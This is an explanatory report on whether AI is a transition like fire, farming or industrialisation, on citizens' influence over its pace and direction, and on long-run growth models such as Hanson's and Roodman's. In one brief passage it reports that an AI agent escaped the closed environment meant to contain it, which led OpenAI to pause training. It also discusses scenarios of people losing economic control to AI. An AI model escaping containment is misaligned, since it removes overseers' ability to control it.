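# Is AI a turning point like fire or farming, and do ordinary citizens have a say in it?

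## What is claimed when AI is compared with fire or farming?

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) published a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. For about a decade, some economists, AI researchers and company heads have compared AI with the largest changes in human history, including the move from hunting and gathering to farming, the Industrial Revolution, and even the mastery of fire.

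Whether the comparison is sound is a separate question from whether ordinary citizens have any influence over how fast AI arrives and what its makers build it for. Elections and laws could shape even an enormous change, and they could fail to shape a modest one.

### The statement of July 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists four organisers of the statement: the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Anton Korinek of Virginia (on leave at the AI company Anthropic), and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen of the first signers were Nobel laureates. The Decoder lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them. Two days later the list had nearly 2,000 names, from Krugman on the political left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the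 right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build AI, also signed, according to Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026).

The signers write that AI *may* become much more powerful, that this *could* transform the economy, and that it *could* bring large-scale job losses as well as big gains in living standards. They drop this caution only in the last sentence, where they write that economists, policymakers and technology leaders *must* act now to understand the economics and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. They give no probability and no figures for growth or employment. Axios attributed the broad agreement to a text that the organisers had kept "tight and vague".

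The laureates' signatures are good evidence that serious economists think a change of this size is possible, but rather weak evidence that they think it likely. Lichtenberg describes Acemoglu, for example, as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity. Acemoglu signed anyway, citing the need to redirect AI so that it works for workers and society. That reason holds whether the change turns out to be huge or moderate.

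John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked the "must". He granted that AI might have big effects and carry risks, but complained, in a comment Axios quoted, that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Acemoglu thinks the companies have already set a course for AI by chasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do almost anything a human can. He calls this an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. On that view, leaving AI alone means accepting the companies' course. Cochrane and Acemoglu could agree about the size of the change and still disagree about whether anyone should steer it. The signers addressed experts, officials and executives, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore has objected that this leaves out the public.

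### Where the comparison came from

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has been comparing AI with fire since January 2018, to make two different points. In the interview behind Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018), he used the comparison to warn of danger, since fire is useful but people have to be careful with it. At Davos on January 24, he used it to describe the scale of AI's importance, calling AI "more profound than electricity or fire", in the wording of the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the line on American television five years later and added that the technology would one day be far more capable than anything people had seen. It is hard to say what would prove the Davos claim wrong, because "profound" is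 not a quantity that can be measured.

The comparison with farming and industry has a more careful origin. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy would use "transformative AI" to mean future AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The organisation estimated at least a 10% chance that someone would develop such AI by 2036, which is consistent with thinking it quite unlikely.

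Most readers took the definition to mean a smaller change than intended. In a later note, Open Philanthropy blamed the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, the note's author charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the later "industrial revolutions" of electricity and computing. The chart omits farming because most of the change it brought came before anyone kept records.

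The note also separates the arrival of the technology from its effects. It suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed, although most of it was still to come. AI might likewise "lock in" a change of that size decades before the effects appear. This is a reasonable way to think about slow transitions, but it makes the forecast hard to check. If the economy were still growing at its usual rate in 2036, an observer might be unable to tell whether Open Philanthropy had been right. The note calls the forecast "very contentious" and does not try to defend it.

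### Four claims in one comparison

Talk of fire and farming runs together at least four claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

The most familiar claim is that AI will raise economic output, or its growth rate, by an amount comparable to industrialisation rather than to an ordinary invention. The July statement is mostly about this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, holds a bolder version. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) printed a lecture he gave in October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, where he told bankers and officials to expect science as a whole to speed up. Clark said "The singularity is here", where the July signers wrote "may". By singularity he meant the point at which AI drives progress so quickly that people struggle to keep up.

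Growth in world output doesn't show how most people live, because output can rise sharply, and by much the same amount, whether the gains are widely shared or go to a few. When the statement came out, Agrawal said that AI may raise living standards broadly or concentrate wealth severely, depending on how societies rebuild their political and economic systems.

Permanence is also separate from the size of a change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventor patented the layout in 1878, and hardly anyone expects it to change, even though many people now think it is a poor one. The change was small enough that nobody would call it a revolution. In principle, a large change could also be temporary.

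The last claim, that people will stop being the most capable decision-makers on the planet, has the least precedent. It is usually made using the word *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). He doubted that humanity could keep control of unconstrained *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then continue that research. Elon Musk announced the same day that superintelligence "has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Wang was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers,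 with the help of the company's Claude model. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams covered the exchange, so it is weak evidence for either announcement.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has described how people might lose control of the economy without any machine seizing it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not the company's, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. He asks the reader to suppose that they do this better than human competitors, even those who use AI, and his argument depends on that premise. Human managers would then only slow the firm down, and its owners would have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. If the same thing happened in every industry, competition would push people out of the decisions that run the economy. Ball thinks that many in the technology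 industry quietly expect this outcome, which he does not welcome.

With fire, farming and steam, people still made the decisions. A farmer decided when to sow, and a mill owner could shut off the engine. Someone who believes the claim about decision-makers should therefore find the usual comparisons too small, and some people do. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, uses forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale" to consider an AI that would score 10, above agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb. The only earlier event with that score is the emergence of our species. The post's author considers this possibility even though he spends much of his time arguing that people overestimate AI's near-term effects.

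### Why electricity ranks below farming

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, researchers at Wichita State University and Cambridge, tried to define "transformative" more precisely. They first ask whether a change is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They then ask how *broad* the change is, meaning how many parts of life it touches, and how *extreme*, meaning how large it is for its time. They use the answers to distinguish three levels of transformative change.

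| Level | What AI could do | Closest case in history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Change one domain, such as warfare or education, for good | Nuclear weapons and war |
| Transformative | Change most important aspects of life for good, typically with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Do all of that, and also shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically or reverse trends that had looked permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

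Electricity easily passes the tests of permanence and breadth. Abolishing it now would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life through the collapse of healthcare and trade alone. It is a standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. But it does not pass the test of extremity. Farming turned bands of hunter-gatherers into large settled civilisations, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that electricity by itself did not change society so fundamentally. It also did not change long-run trends as industrialisation did. In their plots of world output and war-making capacity over some 4,000 years, the only sharp change in slope comes with the industrial revolution.

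The ranking is weak in that it partly compares a whole with one of its parts. The industrial revolution, as the two researchers use the term, includes steam, coal and the whole era of growth that followed, and electricity was one technology within that era. They partly concede the problem, accepting that no single technology has clearly brought about a radical transformation alone, and that clusters of technologies seem to have done so together with other social factors. They argue that AI might still qualify because it is less a single invention than a method that produces a cluster of them.

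Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "radically transformative" for what Open Philanthropy calls "transformative". This report uses "transformative" in Open Philanthropy's sense from here on. To be more profound than electricity, as Pichai claims, AI would have to reach the top level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's table, which doesn't include fire or the claim about decision-makers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could transform society radically without matching human intelligence, for instance through many separate systems that together do most jobs.

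### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

These arguments are mostly about *frontier AI*, the most capable systems at a given time. Each system is built around a model, a program that engineers train rather than write line by line. They feed it enormous amounts of text and other data while an automatic process adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. The Week's *The god in the machine* notes that the number of parameters went from millions to more than a trillion within a few years. Once trained, one model can work in many fields. Clark's examples for 2026 are mathematics, the search for new drugs and the remote operation of laboratory equipment, and he stresses that all of them rely on the same underlying technology and most on the same frontier model. This versatility is the main reason people compare AI with farming or electricity rather than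 with, say, the jet engine.

Few companies can afford to compete. Anews names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the firms spending heavily on more capable systems. The newest models change from month to month. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new releases in November 2026.

Companies train AI models and use them to answer users' requests in *data centres*, large buildings that house computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. The Week reports that servers for AI alone used enough electricity in 2024 to supply more than 7.2 million homes. Data centres matter to the question of public influence because they need land, water, a grid connection and usually somebody's permission. The models themselves are files, made in places few citizens ever come near.

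### What would count as a say

A "say" in AI can mean three things, some much stronger than others. The weakest is being heard. On November 21, 2026, for example, opponents of AI held a March Against AI Extinction in London, which Common Dreams mentions, but no company or government had to act on it. A stronger say is changing a decision. Residents do this if they object to a data centre and the developer moves the site because of them, even though the developer was free to build there and kept the power to decide.

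The strongest form of say is the power to stop or require something, whatever the company prefers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would use this power to prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. If Congress passed the bill, voters would have exercised that power through their representatives, but until then it only lets its supporters be heard.

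People can also influence either the pace of AI or its direction. *Pace* is how fast companies develop AI and put it to use. OpenAI changed the pace in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. *Direction* is what companies build AI to do, and for whom. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has asked all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people and customers instead of to recursive self-improvement. That request is about direction, though it would presumably slow development too. Both examples come from inside the industry, since OpenAI chose to pause and Zuckerberg was addressing his competitors.

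Some suspect that the grand comparisons themselves weaken the public's position. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If that were so, voters would have nothing left to decide. Some of these leaders now reject the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Wang calls that assumption lazy thinking. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society should decide how much smarter than themselves people will let AI become.

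He and Brockman suggest measuring progress towards such limits by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that he and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

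## What did fire, farming and industry change, and did anyone choose them?

Altman said that society should decide how capable AI may become, which assumes that society can. But no assembly voted for fire, farming or industry, and if nobody chose those, perhaps nobody can choose AI. Whether that follows depends on how the earlier changes came about, how many people made the decisions, and how soon the people living through them were better off.

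### Fire

In *Catching Fire*, the Harvard anthropologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking gave people more calories from the same food and cut the energy they spent digesting it, so they could support bigger brains (summarised in Harvard Magazine's *How cooking made us human*). He thinks this happened in *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that appeared roughly two million years ago and had a smaller gut and a larger brain than earlier species. If he is right, fire changed the human body far more than ploughs or steam engines did.

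It is hard to date when humans first controlled fire. In *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, Wrangham accepts that archaeologists have found little sign of fire from before about 400,000 years ago, but he argues from anatomy that cooking began earlier. Early humans had weak jaws and small teeth, so it is hard to see how they lived on raw food, and later changes in the body look too small for something as important as the start of cooking.

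His critics give more weight to the lack of hearths. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues that brains began to grow well before the first good evidence that people controlled fire. *Man the Fat Hunter* accepts that *Homo erectus* used fire at a few sites, but attributes regular use to its successors, from about 400,000 years ago. Making a fire can also use more calories than cooking gains, and *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* proposes that people first kept fires to preserve and protect meat.

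Genetic data don't settle when cooking began. *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* reports that the genes that seem to have adapted to cooking all predate the split between our lineage and the Neanderthals', which happened between 275,000 and 765,000 years ago. That rules out a recent start but fits both Wrangham's date and his critics'.

The newest evidence supports Wrangham a little. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) studied the bones of small mammals that owls had left in a South African cave. Burnt bone glows red under blue light when viewed through a red filter. All 32 of the white and grey bones the team tested from the older of two layers glowed, and infrared analysis confirmed that each was burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so somebody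 must have carried fire inside between 1.07 and 1.79 million years ago. But the team found no evidence of cooking there. They think the visitors fetched fire from the landscape and kept it burning until it went out.

Making fire is a different skill, and the oldest evidence for it is much younger. At Barnham in Suffolk, a team led by the British Museum found heated clay, shattered flint handaxes and two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint. According to the Natural History Museum's *Groundbreaking discovery shows humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier*, the site is about 400,000 years old, while the previous record, from northern France, was 50,000 years old. The team spent four years ruling out a wildfire. Their tests showed temperatures above 700°C and repeated burning in the same place. Pyrite is rare in the area, so people probably brought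 it there on purpose.

The pyrite matters because earlier claims of fire-making lacked it. *Use it or lose it* criticises a 2018 study that inferred fire-making from wear marks on Neanderthal handaxes that had no trace of pyrite. Outside specialists found Barnham more convincing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago*, Andreu Ollé, who has published with one of the excavators, considered the evidence solid, although he would have expected people to start by rubbing plant materials together.

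The fires at Wonderwerk and Barnham are at least 670,000 years apart, and the people at Barnham were probably early Neanderthals. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, suggests thinking of the discovery as a set of long processes rather than an event. Over such a period, nobody could have accepted or refused fire on humanity's behalf. Wrangham notes that modern humans don't seem able to survive on raw wild food, so anyone living off the land could not give up fire now.

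### Farming

Farming began around 10,000 BCE. Communities in the Middle East, China, Mexico and several other places took it up independently over thousands of years.

Farming's clearest effect was on population. Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, cites estimates that the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and about 10 million by 7000 BCE. Our species had taken hundreds of thousands of years to reach 4 million.

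Karnofsky guesses that life got worse for the average person, mainly because of hierarchy. Among many nomadic foragers, leadership was temporary. The Shoshone of North America had "rabbit bosses", who led rabbit hunts because they had shown skill at them, but had no authority outside the hunt. Settled societies had rulers with power over everyone else, and most early farming states seem to have had slaves. Karnofsky also thinks violent death was perhaps twice as common in settled, unequal societies as among nomads, though he calls the evidence uncertain.

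Farming may not be the only cause of this. Foragers on the Northwest Coast of North America settled in large villages, ranked one another, owned slaves and went to war for food stores and land, so staying in one place and accumulating wealth may matter more than growing crops. It is also unclear how common such societies were before farming. Karnofsky estimates that anywhere from half to nearly all people then lived as egalitarian nomads, and if it was only half, farming made much less difference.

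It is harder to show that farming damaged people's health. Average height is a rough guide to how well people eat, and Karnofsky's figures for men are 1.60 to 1.68 metres before farming and 1.64 to 1.69 metres for Europeans long afterwards. Childhood deaths seem to have been about equally common in both periods. Estimates of life expectancy vary widely. Foragers studied in modern times live about 35 years on average, much like Swedes in the 18th century, but some archaeologists' estimates for prehistoric people are closer to 20. If the lower estimate is correct, health improved, and Karnofsky says he might then abandon his view that life got worse. The figures suggest that health took a very long time to improve after farming began, but they don't establish that farmers were sicker than foragers.

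Farming could spread without making anyone healthier, because it fed more people on the same land and so farmers would come to outnumber foragers. A band that refused to plant crops could keep its way of life for a time, but it could not stop its neighbours from planting them. After enough generations the farmers could not have gone back to foraging, since wild food would probably not have fed them all. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call this "lock-in" and give the QWERTY keyboard as a small example.

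### Industry

Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a project he began for Open Philanthropy and finished in his own time, follows six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. They are:

- life expectancy at birth
- gross domestic product (GDP) per person, a measure of average income
- the share of people in extreme poverty, on less than a dollar a day
- energy capture, meaning the food, fuel and raw materials that each person uses per day
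- war-making capacity
- the share of people living in democracies

Muehlhauser includes war-making capacity in a list about human well-being as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

All six lines bend sharply upwards shortly after 1800. Before then, average life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years over almost three millennia. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Even the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed almost a tenth of the world's people, left no lasting bend in the lines.

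The flat part of the chart is much less reliable than the steep part. For half of the measures, it is largely an assumption. Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line for life expectancy, based on historians' general view that it lay between 25 and 30 years. He did much the same for extreme poverty before 1820, when actual estimates begin. He set democracy at zero for every year before 1800, when his data begin. The figures for energy and war-making come from the historian Ian Morris, who estimated them only for the leading regions of East and West. The GDP series covers the whole world, but it is also a reconstruction.

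I don't think these weaknesses change the main result. GDP per person in 2000 was over 30 times the top of the earlier range, so even if the old estimates were wrong by a factor of three, the rise would still be far larger than any before it. But the weaknesses are a good reason not to read much into the exact shape of the lines before 1800.

A more serious limitation is that the chart omits happiness, trust and friendship, for which Muehlhauser found no long-run data. It also omits slavery, because he gave up trying to estimate how many people lived in it. For convenience, he assumes that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the bend, though he admits that this is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

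### Who gained first from the factories

What happened over a few decades also doesn't show up on a chart covering 3,000 years. Pete Maw, a historian at the University of Leeds, reports in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only very slowly until at least the 1860s, while income per person grew much faster. Workers' share of the national income fell while landowners and manufacturers took more. The economic historian Robert Allen named this lag "Engels' pause", after Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels.

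The national average doesn't show how much wages differed by region. After about 1770, wages in the industrial north of England rose well above those in the rural south, where they stagnated. So industry did raise pay where the factories were. The records are patchy, particularly for women and children, but they suggest that the workers who missed out on higher wages were often those with no factories nearby.

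Despite their wages, northern workers had poor health and short lives. Around 1840, life expectancy at birth was 45 years in rural Surrey but 25 in Manchester, the leading factory town, 26 in Liverpool and 27 in Glasgow. Average life expectancy in England and Wales had risen from 25 in 1721 to 41 in 1826, but then stalled and was 40 in 1850. British men also became shorter during the period. Maw thinks the big improvements in health came mostly in the 20th century, through public health measures, medicine, better diets and education.

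Industrialisation still brought large gains in the long run. Maw says that average income in England has grown at least fourteenfold since the mid-18th century, and that lifespans have more than doubled. British workers at the time were also better paid than most workers in Europe and Asia. But someone born in Manchester in 1800 could live even a long life and die before much of the gain arrived. The benefits of industrialisation went largely to people other than those it had harmed.

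### The changes side by side

The last row of the table describes what would happen if the larger claims about AI were right. Its figure of a decade comes from the economists' statement of July 2026.

| Change | How long it took | Who took the decisions | Who gained first | Could people undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | At least 670,000 years from the oldest good evidence of use to the oldest evidence of making | Countless small groups, from more than one human species | Probably whoever sat around the fire | Hardly, once human bodies needed cooked food |
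| Farming | Thousands of years | Very many households and villages, in several parts of the world | Unclear; rulers did better than most | Hardly, once there were too many people for wild food |
| Industry | About 70 years in Britain, much longer worldwide | Many inventors, factory owners, investors and officials | Landowners and manufacturers, well before most workers | Only through a catastrophe |
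| AI, if the claim is right | Perhaps a decade or a few | A few companies for the most capable systems; millions of firms and people for their use | Unknown; the owners of AI companies are a reasonable guess | Perhaps, until people and firms come to depend on it |

Only an extraordinary catastrophe could undo industrialisation. Muehlhauser guesses that he would begin to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if an event killed 15% of the world's population, about 1.1 billion people, within three decades. He calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary because nothing in recorded history has come close to it.

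The table also shows that the gains arrived at very different speeds. A fire warmed the person who made it the same evening, but the average person waited generations to benefit from farming and industry. So even if AI is as big a change as the Industrial Revolution, people alive today may not benefit from it.

### Does it follow that nobody can choose AI?

Nobody chose fire, farming or industry as a whole. A family decided to plant a field and a manufacturer decided to buy an engine, but neither was deciding whether the world should have agriculture or factories. Nobody could have foreseen where all those decisions would lead, and for most of the period no institution could have acted on such a forecast.

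Most of these obstacles are weaker for frontier AI. Only a few companies build it, and they depend on data centres, which are hard to hide. Today's governments can find both and in many cases refuse the permits. In 8000 BCE there were no officials, and nobody could have found out where farming was spreading. Unlike early farmers, the leaders of AI companies also announce in advance that they expect to change the world.

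The industrial revolution is another reason to doubt that large changes are unstoppable. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world, and no industrial revolution followed. As Muehlhauser reads them, historians disagree about which conditions the industrial revolution required but agree that there were several. A change that needs many things can fail if one of them is missing. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, electricity, skilled engineers and enormous investment, so a government that controls any of these has some control over how fast AI develops.

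Competition is a better argument that AI is inevitable than the lack of a vote is. Foragers who disliked farming couldn't prevent it, because the farmers around them kept growing in number. An AI company that holds back may likewise fall behind one that doesn't, and a country may fear the same about its rivals. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 applied only to OpenAI. But a few large firms can coordinate more easily than thousands of scattered villages could. Four companies can in principle reach an agreement, or a government can impose one on all of them, though companies in different countries would need more than one government. AI would be more like farming in this respect if training became cheap or if anyone could copy capable models for free.

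Having few decision-makers also doesn't by itself help ordinary citizens. It makes deliberate choice possible, but at present a small group of executives and investors makes most of the choices. Voters benefit from this concentration only if their governments are willing and able to use it. Otherwise, AI could be chosen more deliberately than fire, farming or industry and still leave the public with less of a say than early farmers had over their own fields.

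Control over building AI is also much more concentrated than control over using it. Once a model is on sale, millions of employers, schools, hospitals and households decide how to use it, much as thousands of mill owners decided how to use steam. A rule for a few developers could slow the arrival of more capable systems, but it wouldn't determine whether a hospital uses those systems to help its nurses or to employ fewer nurses.

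## Does the long record of economic growth point to another such change?

Farming and industry each left the world economy growing many times faster than before. A few economists have asked whether that record points to another jump in growth, whatever technology might cause it. If it does, the forecast that AI will transform the economy needs less evidence specific to AI than it would if output had always grown by 2 or 3% a year.

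Some economists see a few long eras of steady growth, with a jump between one era and the next. Others see growth speeding up all along, because larger economies produce more new ideas.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the first view. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the past into *growth modes*, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

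Nobody measured world output until the last century or two, so Hanson started from a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had estimated early output from population. Most people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people meant roughly twice as much output. Hanson replaced DeLong's figures for the earliest periods with more recent estimates, largely from genetics. His series begins two million years ago with about 10,000 people and has 54 points, only two of them from before 10,000 BCE.

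He then looked for a few steadily growing curves that would reproduce the series when combined. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, in which case a fast-growing curve that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a long time and then overtakes the rest. Four added curves fit well, with an average error of 1.8%, but one of them, which doubles every 58 years, has no obvious meaning. It seems to be there only because the shift to industry was slower than simple addition allows.

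Hanson therefore tried a formula that economists use for inputs that can replace one another to some degree:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one. The formula takes its name from the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The power a sets how abrupt the change is. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, total output is simply the larger of x and y, and the economy switches modes at once. The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is close to zero, the change is slow because these weights stay similar even when y has become much larger than x.

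Three curves joined this way fit slightly better than four added ones, with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

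The first row gives the growth of the largest animal brains, which Hanson includes as the trend that came before human populations could grow. For farming, a is 2.4, a sharp change, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry, a is only 0.094, a more gradual change. Better farming freed workers for the factories, and factories made better farm tools, so growth in each economy helped the other.

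Hanson thinks that a new mode of growth can exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one raises the whole economy's growth rate to match its own. He pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two for decades, as a possible sign of the next mode.

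### From three ratios to a doubling every fortnight

Hanson estimates the next mode's speed by assuming that the next jump will resemble an earlier one. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio in the table gives a new doubling time of 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

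Those figures are far less precise than they look. They come from three ratios, one of which concerns animal brains, so the economic evidence is only two transitions. They also depend heavily on the formula. The four added curves fit almost as well, and with them the same method predicts a next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Even four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, which no large economy has sustained. Hanson's method therefore gives some support for the idea that another jump would be large, but very little for a figure in weeks.

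His dates are weaker still, as he partly accepts. When he used only data from before 1900, his preferred formula got industry's doubling time almost right but put the change of mode in about 2060 instead of 2020. If the industrial mode brought as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives the date only as "within a century or so", and predicts that the economy will then move within five years to doubling every month or faster. One reader objected that if this happened in 2130, most people who had heard the prediction would be dead.

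Part of the model can already be checked. In the model, 2020 is halfway through the change to industry, so growth that year should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, about 5.5% a year. At that rate the economy doubles every 12 or 13 years. It actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to figures used by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy. Different ways of measuring output may explain some of the gap, but there is no sign of the continuing acceleration that Hanson's preferred fit implies.

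### One accelerating curve

The rival view has a clearer explanation of why growth should speed up. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assumed that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea without using it up. He also assumed that for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is called *hyperbolic growth*. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with more people at the start had faster technological change and population growth.

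Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied the idea to world output since 10,000 BCE. The core of his model is a short equation:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is steady whatever the economy's size. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, as Kremer found for population. Roodman puts B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

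If B is above zero, output becomes infinite at a definite date, and it takes only a few steps to find it. Call the growth rate g. When y grows at rate g, y^B grows at rate B × g, and so does g itself. In a short time, then, g rises by B × g² per year, which is the same as saying that 1/g falls by B per year. When 1/g reaches zero, growth is infinite. The time left is therefore

1 / (B × current growth rate)

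If the growth rate g starts at 3%, 1/g starts at about 33.3 and falls by 0.55 a year, reaching zero after about 61 years. The economy would take 19 years to double, then 13, then 9, then 6, with infinitely many doublings within those 61 years.

Roodman's own median year for the explosion is earlier, at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a newer version of his technical paper, gives the same median. His date is earlier because his model uses the economy's size, not its recent growth rate, to calculate how fast it should be growing. With B at 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, far above the actual rate.

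Roodman added random shocks to the model because history is full of plagues and wars. He hoped they would make an explosion in growth possible without making it inevitable. The shocks did affect the timing. When he ran the model from 10,000 BCE, one simulated economy took off by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE. But when he started it from 2019, the chance that growth would never explode was one in 10^69. That figure holds only if the equation is right and stays right, which is the most doubtful assumption.

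### Why nobody expects an infinite economy

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a similar curve for population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has passed, and the growth rate of world population has roughly halved since its peak of 2.1% in 1968.

Roodman doesn't take his infinity literally either. New ideas take time to spread, and in a model with such delays output can become enormous but not infinite. When he let economic growth deplete natural resources in his model, output shot up and then collapsed. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* dates the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, and interprets it as a move to "qualitatively new behaviour". On that reading, the equation will stop working before that date and can't be used to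 predict what comes afterwards.

The long trend of accelerating growth may already have ended. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) argues that the time the economy took to double shrank for most of history, and was on course to reach zero in the early 21st century, until the trend broke in about 1960. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the break in the early 1970s. Growth has not sped up since. World Bank data in *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) show the world's growth rate falling from about 3.2% in 1980 to 2.7% in 2014.

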